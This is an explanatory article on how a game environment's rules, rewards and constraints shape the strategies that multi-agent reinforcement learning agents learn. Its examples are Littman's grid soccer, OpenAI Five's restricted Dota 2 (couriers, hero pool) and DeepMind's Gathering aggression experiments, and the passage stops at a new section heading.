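# How the rules of a game environment shape what multi-agent AIs learn

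## How the rules of a game become a learned strategy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error while their actions affect one another. Much of the research uses games because they have rules and a score, and a computer can run thousands of matches at once. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system built by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. The match used a restricted version of the game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes (the characters that players choose between), and the designers had removed the items that let one player control several units at once.

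Simplifications like these matter because the program trains on a simulated version of the game, not the game as people know it. This simulation, called the environment, includes the map, rules, resources, permitted actions and observations. The designers also choose the reward and the range of conditions that training covers. Together, these make up the specification, which is everything the designers fix before training starts. If the specification changes, a different strategy may earn the most reward.

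### A small game of soccer

*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) uses a soccer game small enough to follow by hand. Two players, A and B, occupy different squares on a four-by-five grid, and one of them has the ball. On every turn, each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two choices in random order. A player who takes the ball into the opposing goal scores a point, and play restarts. The collision rule affects strategy the most. If a player tries to step onto an occupied square, that player stays put and the ball goes to the player already there.

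An agent is a program that observes this game and chooses actions. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In a game this small, the policy can be a list of probabilities for the five actions in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's reward, a number that is plus one for scoring a goal and minus one for conceding one.

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when more reward has followed them. In Q-learning, the simpler of the two methods Littman tried, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of situation $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates all the reward still to come. After every move the agent adjusts one entry:

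$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $V(s')$ is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.9 in this game) makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose A has the ball and steps east into B. No goal follows, so $r$ is zero, but under the collision rule B has the ball in the new situation. Once the table reflects that losing the ball leads to conceding goals, $V(s')$ is low, and A's entry for stepping into B drops. B's entry for standing still rises for the same reason. After enough repetitions, B has a defence that nobody programmed, which Littman describes as standing where the other player wants to go. If the rule instead let the player who bumps into someone keep the ball,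 blocking would still make the attacker lose a turn, but it would no longer win possession, and a defender would have less reason to learn it.

An agent also needs opponents to learn from. Littman trained one Q-learning agent against an opponent that moved at random and another against a second learner of the same design, for a million steps each. The two agents learned different strategies, though the rules and the algorithm were the same. Both beat the random opponent in more than 99% of completed games. Against a hand-written player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, the agent trained against the random opponent won 26.1% of completed games, and the agent trained against another learner won 76.3%. Littman put the gap down to luck and thought a slightly different hand-written player could have reversed it, so the result doesn't establish that learning opponents teach better soccer.

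Agents usually train through self-play, in which they play against current or past copies of themselves. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that an untrained agent would never win against a strong human, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A copy is always about as good as the agent, so the agent can win some games. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, because an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle other opponents.

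### The same game in symbols

The general form of such a game is a Markov game. At each step, the game is in some state, and every player receives an observation and picks an action. The rules produce the next state from the current state and all the players' actions, sometimes with an element of chance. Every player then receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

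For $n$ players, the parts are:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states. A state of grid soccer is two positions and a record of who has the ball, which makes $20 \times 19 \times 2 = 760$ states.
- $O_i(s)$, what player $i$ observes in state $s$. Both soccer players see everything. A Dota 2 team sees only the surroundings of its own units and buildings.
- $\mathcal{A}_i$, the actions open to player $i$.
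- $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the transition rule: the probability that state $s'$ follows when the players take actions $a_1$ to $a_n$ in state $s$.
- $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the reward to player $i$.
- $\mu$, the distribution from which the game draws its starting state.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in light of what player $i$ has observed. What training tries to raise is the expected discounted return, for which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, use the letter $U$:

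$$U_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})\right]$$

The sum adds player $i$'s rewards over the steps $t$ of a match. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal now counts 1 and a goal ten steps from now counts about 0.35. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the randomness, including the starting state, the transitions and the players' random choices. Player $i$'s return depends on every player's policy, so a policy can be judged only in relation to the other players' policies.

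Littman also reads the discount factor as the probability that play continues after each move. He points out that without some discount, the best plan in many games is to postpone risky actions forever. By choosing the discount factor, the designer sets how patient the agent is. Berner and colleagues express this patience as a horizon, $H = T_{\text{step}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $T_{\text{step}}$ is the game time between decisions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their agent decided every 0.133 seconds, so $\gamma = 0.9993$ gave a horizon of about three minutes. When they resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

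### Where a designer acts

A designer can change the game in four places, each of which corresponds to particular symbols.

| What the designer sets | Part of the Markov game | An example in grid soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and dynamics | $T$ | Who gets the ball after a collision |
| Interface | $O_i$ and $\mathcal{A}_i$ | Hiding an opponent more than two squares away |
| Rewards and penalties | $r_i$ | A small bonus for winning the ball |
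| Training conditions | $\mu$, and any parameters that vary between matches | Random starting squares, or a grid whose size changes |

The boundaries between these parts of a game are partly a matter of convention. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) put the states, actions and transition rule under "environment" and the reward, starting states, discount and match length under "task", so that one environment can host many tasks. One design decision can also change several parts. For example, taking an item out of Dota 2 removes actions and changes what can happen next.

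Experiments in robotics suggest that an agent's learning depends heavily on parts of the environment other than the transition rule. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) took simulated robot tasks that engineers had already tuned for learning and undid one design choice at a time. A robot hand scored 38,777 with all the choices in place. It scored 21,530 when the agent had to issue raw motor commands, 2,114 with unprocessed observations, and zero when reward came only rarely or when every attempt began from the same state. The effects differed by task, and a simulated humanoid lost only about a quarter of its score when it always started from the same state. These tasks involve single robots with no opponents, so the results suggest that competitive games may also be sensitive to such choices but don't show how large the effects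 would be.

### Why other learners amplify a change

With one learner, a rule change has one round of consequences. The agent adapts and the matter is settled. With two, each learner is part of the other's surroundings. If A can see the whole state, the transition rule that A experiences is

$$T_A(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_B(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

an average over B's possible actions $b$, weighted by how often B takes them. The designer edits $T$. But B then learns too, which changes $\pi_B$, so A's surroundings shift a second time without anyone touching the rules.

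Under the altered collision rule, blocking no longer wins the ball, so B's best response (the policy with the highest return against A's current policy) might be to stay near the goal and delay A. A had been avoiding B to keep the ball but can now run straight ahead, which changes B's best response again. A designer who worked out only B's first change would mispredict how the agents play.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the scale of the effect with a one-player version of Go. A lone player who must surround territory with black stones on a 19 by 19 board has nothing left to learn after discovering that placing stones along the edge is enough. Adding a second player who places white stones between the first player's moves turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

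Their paper, a self-described manifesto, relies more on argument than measurement, but it is careful about the limits. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the chain of responses can cycle endlessly. In games with few strategies, it should settle near a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Play can also change while the rules stay the same. The chess openings that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, preferred midway through training had disappeared by the later stages. A new style of play that appears after a rule change is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the rule caused it.

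### Why a rule may change nothing

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), as in most work of this kind, agents are not given the rules at the start and must explore to learn which behaviours lead to reward. A rule therefore affects an agent's policy only through situations the agent has reached, and agents may never find the best available strategy.

If a strategy in grid soccer needs one particular sequence of ten moves, an agent that picks among the five actions at random will find it about once in ten million attempts. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had far more options, with 8,000 to 80,000 actions available at an average step. Teams in Dota 2 can gain an advantage by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral creature. Early in training the agents were too weak to fight it, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned never to go near it.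 Berner and colleagues randomised Roshan's health during training, sometimes to almost nothing, to make the fight easier to learn.

A learning algorithm can fail to find the strategy that a game's rules favour. In grid soccer, a clever defender can block any predictable attack forever, so a good attacker has to randomise, but Q-learning looks for deterministic policies. When Littman froze his two Q-learning agents and trained a fresh challenger against each, neither agent won any games. Agents trained with his other method, minimax-Q, which can learn to randomise and optimises against the worst-case opponent, won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers.

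When a rule change does not alter how agents play, either the new strategy earns no more reward or the agents never found it. Network size can affect whether they find it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) found that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, a game of competition for apples, and attributed this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival.

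### What a constraint is for

Designers constrain games for different reasons, and the reason determines what counts as success. Some constraints make training feasible. OpenAI removed items from Dota 2 that involve controlling several units, to avoid extra technical work, and used a hand-written script to control the courier, a unit that carries items to heroes. Other constraints make matches against people fair. OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a typical human visual reaction, and its designers tried to give it only information that a human player could get. Still others let researchers study behaviour. In Gathering, for example, researchers vary how quickly apples grow back and observe whether the agents fight.

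A constraint that serves one of these aims can interfere with another. The courier script gave the agents one less thing to learn, but it also put human-written play into a match that was supposed to test learned play. Similarly, delaying what a soccer agent sees by one turn may be a fair way to give a person a chance against it, but anyone who then uses the agent to study how the collision rule shapes defence is also studying the effects of the delay.

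Aids to training carry a similar risk, because they can change which policy is best. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared extra rewards for progress with changes to the environment that made the task easier to learn, and the agents with the extra rewards performed worse on the original task. Park and colleagues guard against this by defining the problem so that training may use any modified environment, but only the score in the original one counts.

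## Leaving out parts of the real game: the couriers in Dota 2

Throughout its work on Dota 2, OpenAI left out parts of the game. One simplification concerned the courier, the unit that carries items to heroes. OpenAI changed the courier rule partway through training and published an explanation of what its agents had learned under the old rule. The explanation makes sense as game strategy, but there is little evidence for it.

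The two teams in Dota 2 have their bases in opposite corners of a square map. A game ends when one team destroys the main building in the other's base, usually after about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero. Players collect gold, for example by killing creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers that come out of both bases), and spend it on items. Some items make a hero stronger for the rest of the game, while others, such as healing items, work once. A badly wounded hero can walk back to base to recover, but this leaves its team with one fewer fighter, so it helps if the courier can bring healing items to the hero instead.

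OpenAI Five ran five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on the team. The copies learned entirely from self-play, and by April 2019 they had played about 45,000 years of Dota in total (OpenAI, 2019). During the ten months of training, Valve, the game's developer, kept updating the game, and OpenAI kept adding parts it had left out. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so the engineers transferred the trained network to each new version of the environment, which they called surgery. The agent that played under the later courier rule had therefore spent its first weeks learning under the earlier one.

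### What OpenAI left out

When OpenAI (2018) introduced the system in June, both teams had to use the same five heroes. Neither team could fight Roshan, use items that turn a hero invisible, or place wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map. The engineers said most of these limits were there because they hadn't yet integrated those parts of the game, and conceded that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. They lifted all four limits in time for the Benchmark, an exhibition match on 5 August 2018 against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally.

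OpenAI's published rules for the Benchmark still left out a good deal of the game. Players could choose from only 18 heroes. They could not buy Bottle, which restores health, or Divine Rapier, which drops to the ground when its owner dies. The rules also excluded summoned creatures, illusions (copies of a hero) and Scan, an ability that detects enemies in a hidden area. Each team had five invulnerable couriers, one per hero, instead of a single courier that the enemy could kill.

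Making couriers invulnerable required another rule. Players could have used them to search enemy territory for hidden heroes or to absorb attacks aimed at a hero, so they agreed to do neither. In practice, this rule probably restricted only the humans, since a script moved OpenAI Five's couriers.

By the match against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019, OpenAI had removed much of the list.

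| Part of the game | Benchmark, August 2018 | OG match, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 18 | 17 |
| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, killable |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier | Banned | Allowed |
| Control of several units | No summons or illusions | No items that give this control |
| Item purchases and courier movement | Scripted | Scripted |

OpenAI removed one hero, Lich, from the pool because a game update had changed his abilities. Hand-written rules also determined the order in which heroes improved their abilities and which items they kept ready for use.

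### How a courier could change the way a team fights

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a post about two matches later that August, explains how the couriers affected play. Each hero had its own courier, which kept bringing healing items to the front, so the hero did not have to break off an attack when its health ran low. The heroes could therefore keep attacking towards the enemy base, and in OpenAI's account this led the agents to develop their "high-pressure playstyle".

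In an example with invented numbers, a hero has 600 health and loses 5 a second while it attacks. A delivery restores 300 health, and a courier trip takes 60 seconds. With its own courier, the hero falls to 300 health before each delivery and returns to 600 after it, so it can attack indefinitely.

Now suppose five heroes share one courier. Each gets a delivery every 300 seconds, which averages out at 1 health per second. The hero loses 4 a second on balance and lasts $600/(5-1) = 150$ seconds. In general, if a hero has health $H$, loses $d$ a second, and shares a courier with enough others that $k$ heroes take turns, then it lasts

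$$t = \frac{H}{d - R/(k\tau)}$$

seconds, where $R$ is the health that a delivery restores and $\tau$ is the length of a trip. The formula applies as long as the hero loses health faster than deliveries restore it. Two heroes sharing a courier would last 240 seconds each. With no deliveries at all, a hero would last 120 seconds, so a one-fifth share in a courier buys only half a minute.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula spreads each delivery evenly over time. In a real queue, the first hero served gets its healing after a minute and survives for 180 seconds, while the third dies at 120 seconds, a minute before its healing would arrive.

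The scripted purchases probably strengthened the effect. According to Berner and colleagues, a script kept every hero stocked with a set of single-use items until a certain time in the game, replacing each item once the hero used it up. The agents never had to weigh healing against other uses of their gold, and they had this steady supply of healing items in the early and middle parts of the game, when a fast attack does the most damage.

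OpenAI's account doesn't explain why having five couriers would favour attack, given that both teams had them and the defenders healed faster too. A likely reason is that defenders fight close to home and can quickly go back to recover, while attackers would have a longer walk without deliveries. If so, constant attack was a sensible response to the game that the agents trained on, but it would have been a worse idea in the game that professionals play.

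### One courier again, and two defeats

OpenAI Five won the first two games of the Benchmark in less than 25 minutes each. Many observers felt that the extra couriers made the games unlike "Real Dota", and OpenAI decided to replace them with a single courier that enemies could kill. The agents began training with it on 18 August 2018, according to the log in Berner and colleagues, or a day earlier, according to OpenAI's post.

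Four days later the system played at The International, the yearly championship of professional Dota 2. It lost to paiN Gaming on 22 August and to a team of Chinese star players on 23 August. Both games were close for a while, and for the first 20 to 35 minutes OpenAI thought its system had a good chance of winning. OpenAI did not believe the courier change caused the defeats. It said the system needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts.

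The best evidence for OpenAI's view is a private match that the August post leaves out. On 9 August, the system played three games against Team Secret, a professional team, with all five couriers still in place. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two, in 49 and 39 minutes. So the system could lose to professionals without any change to the couriers.

That doesn't clear the courier rule altogether. OpenAI itself had expected the switch to make its agents play worse for a time, and the agents had only a few days to adjust after about seven weeks of training under the old rule. A policy that relies on healing to arrive every minute could easily stay too long in a fight when healing arrives every five. Nobody can tell from the two games whether this happened, because so much else changed in the same week:

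- On 17 August, OpenAI moved the agents to a new version of Dota 2, with new items and abilities.
- On 18 August, along with the courier change, it removed what the log calls "cheating" observations, meaning information that a human player could not have had.
- In the last days before the event, the engineers adjusted the learning rate by hand in the hope of a sudden improvement. They later decided that people under time pressure are bad at this.
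- The opponents were much stronger than those at the Benchmark.
- OpenAI Five no longer picked its heroes in competition with the human team, but played with a line-up fixed beforehand.

The Register (2018) adds that players could now use Bottle, but the log has OpenAI introducing that item only in October.

The choice of heroes alone can decide a game. OpenAI Five played all three Benchmark games under the same courier rule. It picked its own heroes in the first two, and before play began its network estimated its chances of winning at 95% and 76%. In the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. The network's estimate fell to 2.9%, and OpenAI Five lost after 36 minutes (OpenAI, 2018).

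The line-ups at The International were far less lopsided. The Register reported that OpenAI's engineers and the human team had agreed on them to keep the sides balanced, while OpenAI wrote that a third party had provided them. In October the system beat another professional team, Team Lithium, twice with the same line-ups and one courier. Each win took more than 48 minutes. By then the agents had trained for six more weeks, and OpenAI had doubled the size of the network's memory layer.

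OpenAI later attributed the improvement to more training. It had trained the version that beat OG with eight times as much computing power as the one that lost in August, and the newer version won 99.9% of games between the two. OpenAI warned that the newer version had an advantage in these games, because they used the latest release of Dota 2 and the older version had trained on an earlier one.

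OpenAI could have tested the courier rule directly without professional players. Throughout training, it rated its agents by playing them against a fixed set of earlier ones. It could have run the August agent through those games twice, once with one courier per team and once with five, but it published no such comparison. The record supports a modest version of OpenAI's claim, that the system was not yet good enough to beat top professionals reliably under either rule. How much the courier change added to its difficulties is unknown.

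### Did the style outlast the couriers?

The other causal claim is that the extra couriers produced the high-pressure style. If the agents attacked constantly because healing kept arriving, they should have become more cautious once the healing stopped.

The game lengths fit the prediction only loosely. Berner and colleagues list 19 wins in major matches. The median win took about 22 minutes with several couriers per team and about 28 minutes with one. But the earlier opponents included OpenAI's own staff and members of the audience, while the later ones were professional teams, and stronger opponents alone can make a game longer. Human teams also surrendered in several of the shorter games.

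OpenAI Five still won some games quickly. In February 2019 it beat Alliance, a professional team, in 17 minutes with a single courier. Its second game against OG took 21 minutes, and Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* described it as one-sided. The first game lasted 38 minutes, but the attack that turned it came early, about 18 minutes in, when OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered all its own heroes in the middle of the map and marched on OG's base. Its network estimated a 95% chance of victory at that point.

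Human players' descriptions suggest that the style softened but did not disappear. Early in training, the agents went for large group fights and neglected to save up resources. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later agents still relied on group fights and pressed hard when they were ahead, but they backed off and collected gold when they were behind. The final version was more willing than people usually are to attack with a wounded hero. Berner and colleagues warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously, and they offer these remarks only to give a sense of what players told them.

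The later caution might equally be an effect of losing the couriers or of getting better at Dota 2, since people also learn to avoid fights they can't win. The early aggression has several possible causes too. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward, which agents received for events such as gaining gold as well as for winning, probably influenced the style. The agents' horizon also started at 60 seconds and rose to 840 over the project, and an agent that gives little weight to rewards more than a minute away has little reason to save up for later. The engineers saw the early habit of moving as a group of five as a trap, in which the agents took short-term reward and missed gold elsewhere on the map.

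The agent that beat OG might also have kept attacking out of habits it formed under the old rule, because surgery let it inherit what earlier versions had learned. It had gathered about 10,000 of its 45,000 years of experience by The International, nearly all of that with five couriers per team. Over three quarters of its experience came afterwards. That was probably enough training on wins and losses to remove a bad habit, though one that still won games could have survived indefinitely.

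A second agent, Rerun, could have settled this question. OpenAI trained it from scratch after the OG match, using only the final version of the environment, so it never played with five couriers. If Rerun attacked as hard as OpenAI Five did, the extra couriers were not needed for that style. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, but they don't describe how it played. They do report that Rerun's estimates of who was winning the first OG game came to match those of OpenAI Five. The two agents evidently judged positions alike, but this is only weak evidence that they played in a similar style.

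The extra couriers seem to have made constant attack easier to learn and more rewarding, but the agents could probably play much of that style without them.

### Valve gives every player a courier

In November 2019, seven months after the OG match, Valve gave each player a courier in version 7.23 of the official game. Hotspawn expected the new couriers to transform the pace of the game, and Dot Esports noted that teammates would no longer have to share deliveries. The change made the official game more like OpenAI's simplified version, though its courier rules were not necessarily the same.

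However, Valve's couriers could die, which was the most important difference. According to the list of changes in PC Gamer's *Dota 2's big Outlanders Update goes live with new heroes*, a team that killed a courier earned gold and experience, and the owner lost an income of 85 gold a minute until the courier returned. That took 57 seconds at the first level and longer at higher ones. Couriers' speed also fell from 380 to 275, and they could not fly until the fifth level.

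The invented example gives a rough idea of what the lower speed alone does. A 60-second trip would take 83 seconds, and each hero would recover about 3.6 health a second instead of 5. Under attack, a hero would last a little over seven minutes, compared with 150 seconds when five heroes share a courier and indefinitely under the Benchmark rule. A team can further shorten the time enemy heroes last by hunting their couriers. Couriers are invulnerable under OpenAI's rule, so an agent trained under it would never have learned to hunt them or to protect its own.

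Valve's update also shows that the real game changes. OpenAI had to move its system to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played OG. An agent that plays by the exact official rules in April may be playing a simplified or outdated game by November.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

The small pool of heroes was the largest restriction still in place at the OG match. In a normal game, the players choose from all the heroes before play begins, and picking a combination that works well together is a skill in itself. There are 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from 117.

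The smaller hero pool also changed the nature of the contest, because a restriction that applies equally to both sides can suit one of them much better. OpenAI Five had no separate training in choosing heroes. OpenAI used the network to estimate the chance of winning for every possible pair of teams and stored the results. A search program then picked the hero that left the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. Storing every result was practical for the five million pairs in the smaller pool, but would be impossible for the 22 quadrillion in the full game. The human players could not use what they knew about the other 100 heroes.

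Berner and colleagues tested whether training with a larger hero pool would have been feasible. They trained agents with pools of different sizes, drawing each team at random from the pool for every game, and compared how fast the agents improved. With 80 heroes, early training went at about 0.8 times the speed it did with 17, so the agent needed roughly a quarter more training to reach the same rating. From this they guessed that a system with 80 heroes could match theirs with about 20% more training time.

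The experiment is weaker evidence for that guess than it first appears. To keep the comparison fair, every test game used the five heroes in the smallest pool. The results therefore measure how much the extra heroes slowed learning with those five, but they don't measure how well the agent played the other 75. The runs also covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown could get worse later. The agent trained with just five heroes did oddly badly at first, probably because that run was unstable, but they did not look into why.

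OpenAI had already run into this difficulty after The International, when it spent several weeks training with as many as 25 heroes. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. It had no firm explanation. The network may have been too small, the new heroes may have needed better-matched opponents, or they may only have needed more time to catch up with heroes that the agents had been playing for months. The failure to reach professional level in several weeks is compatible with an early slowdown of 20%, because learning the basics of a new hero is much easier than competing with opponents who have mastered theirs.

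### "Real Dota" and the case for starting simple

Critics objected to the restrictions from the beginning. Inverse argued that OpenAI's early system could compete with good human teams only because OpenAI had "dumbed down the rules", and complained that making both teams play the same heroes stopped people from choosing heroes that complemented one another. In June 2018 OpenAI acknowledged that its small set of heroes made the game very different from Dota 2 at the highest level, though less different from an ordinary public match.

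The complaint is right that a win under restricted rules only proves skill at the restricted game, and the couriers show how differently such a game can reward play. Later tests had the same limit. In the days after the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against its system to see whether people could exploit it. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although in 3,140 of those the human side gave up before the end. Twenty-nine teams found ways to beat it. These games allowed only 17 heroes, so any weaknesses that other heroes might have exposed stayed hidden.

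The reasons for starting simple are mainly about engineering. Berner and colleagues say they built a basic version first and added to it, as programmers usually do, and never designed the sequence of restrictions as a curriculum for the agents. Handing each part of the game from a script to the agents took work, and an agent might try a new action, do badly with it and quickly learn never to use it again, even in the few situations where it helps. Introducing parts gradually reduced that risk but didn't remove it. Features that matter only to skilled players are also very hard to test on a beginner, so the engineers needed a strong agent before they could tell whether such features worked.

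Rerun allows a rough check on whether the simple start also helped the agents learn. It trained only on the final version of the game, used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing power, and became the stronger player. Berner and colleagues conclude that if the final environment had been available from the start, there would have been no reason to train on any other. They had to build that environment first, and Rerun also benefited from what they had learned about training in the meantime. Still, OpenAI Five had levelled off below Rerun's skill, so training on the intermediate versions may have made it a weaker player.

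OpenAI never removed the last scripts. Berner and colleagues believed that the agents could eventually have played better by buying their own items and directing their own courier, but the system was already beating the best human team, and they saw no reason to continue. Stopping there was reasonable because the project's goal was to win. But as a result, no version of OpenAI Five had to decide when to send a courier with healing or whether the trip was worth the risk.

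## Setting how scarce a resource is

The couriers in Dota 2 determined how much healing reached each hero, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate their effect. Gathering, the apple-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, is small enough for researchers to change only the supply of a resource.

Two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. A hit doesn't change either agent's score, so the only benefit of firing is time alone with the apples. The researchers varied the return time, which is the number of frames (steps of the game) before a collected apple reappears, and the removal time, which is the number of frames a rival stays out.

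Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network and treated the other as part of its surroundings. A deep Q-network is a version of Q-learning, the method from grid soccer, in which a neural network estimates the table's entries from what the agent sees. The agents trained for 40 million steps, in matches of 1,000 frames. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time that both were in the game.

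Agents fired more when apples took longer to return and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

### When an attack pays

An example with invented numbers shows why both the apple supply and the length of a removal matter. An agent can collect at most 0.2 apples a frame, and it takes 10 frames to aim at the rival and hit it twice. If the map supplies 0.4 apples a frame, both agents can collect at full speed, and removing the rival gains nothing. If the map supplies 0.2, each agent gets 0.1, so an agent that spends 10 frames attacking gives up 1 apple. Removing the rival for 25 frames then gains it an extra 0.1 apples a frame, or 2.5 in total, while a removal of 5 frames gains only 0.5, less than the attacker gave up.

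| Supply per frame | Apples lost while aiming | Gain from a 25-frame removal | Gain from a 5-frame removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In general, if $c$ is the fastest rate at which an agent can collect, $q$ is the supply, $A$ is the time that aiming takes and $L$ is the removal time, then an attack pays when

$$L\,\bigl[\min(c,q)-\min(c,q/2)\bigr] > A\,\min(c,q/2).$$

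The left side is the extra collecting that the removal allows, and the right side is the collecting given up to aim. As the supply falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the left side rises and the right side falls. Below 0.2, both shrink by the same proportion, so further scarcity doesn't make attacking any better relative to collecting.

The agent's patience also matters, because an attacker gives up apples first and gains them later. With a supply of 0.2, a removal time of 25 frames and a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker gives up about 0.96 apples in discounted terms and gains about 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up 0.65 and gains only 0.32. Consistent with this, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors attacked more readily. But where apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack. The apples came back faster than one agent could collect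 them, as in the top row of the table.

The example leaves out many details, such as missed shots and a rival that fires back. It also overstates how much an agent loses by aiming when apples are scarce. At a supply of 0.2, each agent needs only half its time to collect its share, so it could aim while waiting for the next apple and lose almost nothing.

### What the number of shots measures

Since firing is free, agents might fire more when resources are scarce simply because they have less to do. A high rate of firing could then reflect idle time rather than a learned strategy of driving the rival away.

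Agents fired more when removals were longer, which is evidence against this explanation. Keeping a rival out for longer makes a successful attack more valuable, but it doesn't change the supply of apples or make aiming easier. The measure may be flawed, though. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of shots by the time both agents were present. If they also counted shots fired while the rival was away, longer removals would raise the rate even if behaviour stayed the same.

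The rate also depends on how well an agent can learn to aim, which is how the researchers explained why agents with larger networks were more aggressive. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary of the study for a general audience, reports that the more capable agents tried to tag their rivals more often however scarce the apples were. An agent with a small network might therefore rarely fire, even where attacks would benefit it, because it never learned to carry them out.

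By contrast, agents that learned from a larger store of recent moves attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

Counting shots also treats a miss the same as a hit, so an agent with poor aim can look more aggressive than one with good aim. Recording how often agents removed their rivals, and how many apples they collected afterwards, would help. Training agents at the same level of scarcity with a beam that removes nobody would show how much of the firing is unrelated to removing rivals.

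The results fit the break-even reasoning well enough that agents probably learned to exclude their rivals when doing so benefited them. The firing rate roughly indicates how strongly they learned this.

### From trained agents to a payoff table

Researchers usually study cooperation with much simpler games, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe such a game. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy these inequalities:

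- $R > P$, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- $R > S$, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
- $2R > T + S$, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited.
- $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both. The first is greed, a reason to defect against a cooperator. The second is fear, a reason to defect against a defector.

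Three well-known games satisfy them in different ways.

| Game | $R$ | $T$ | $S$ | $P$ | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fear |

Gathering has no single action called "cooperate". An agent is peaceful or aggressive over the course of a whole match, so Leibo and colleagues had to estimate the four payoffs from play:

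1. They treated agents trained with abundant apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors.
2. They chose a return time and a removal time, drew agents from the two groups and matched them for one episode.
3. They entered the rewards in the payoff table, and repeated the matches until the averages settled.
4. They checked the averages against the inequalities, and did the same for other combinations of the two settings.

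Most of the settings that satisfied the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

These estimates may put $S$ lower than it would be for a peaceful agent that was well prepared. The "cooperators" learned to play where apples were plentiful and attacks were rare. When they meet a defector in a scarce environment, they may do badly partly because they never learned to dodge or to collect efficiently when apples are few.

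Pairing agents that did not train together can also distort payoffs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a test in which several pairs of agents trained separately under identical conditions and then swapped partners. In the game Laser Tag, agents lost between 34% and 72% of their reward, depending on the map. In Gathering they lost only 0.3%, presumably because Gathering requires no coordination. The test didn't measure the effect of unfamiliar levels of scarcity, because all the agents had trained under the same settings.

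### Wolfpack and the easier behaviour to learn

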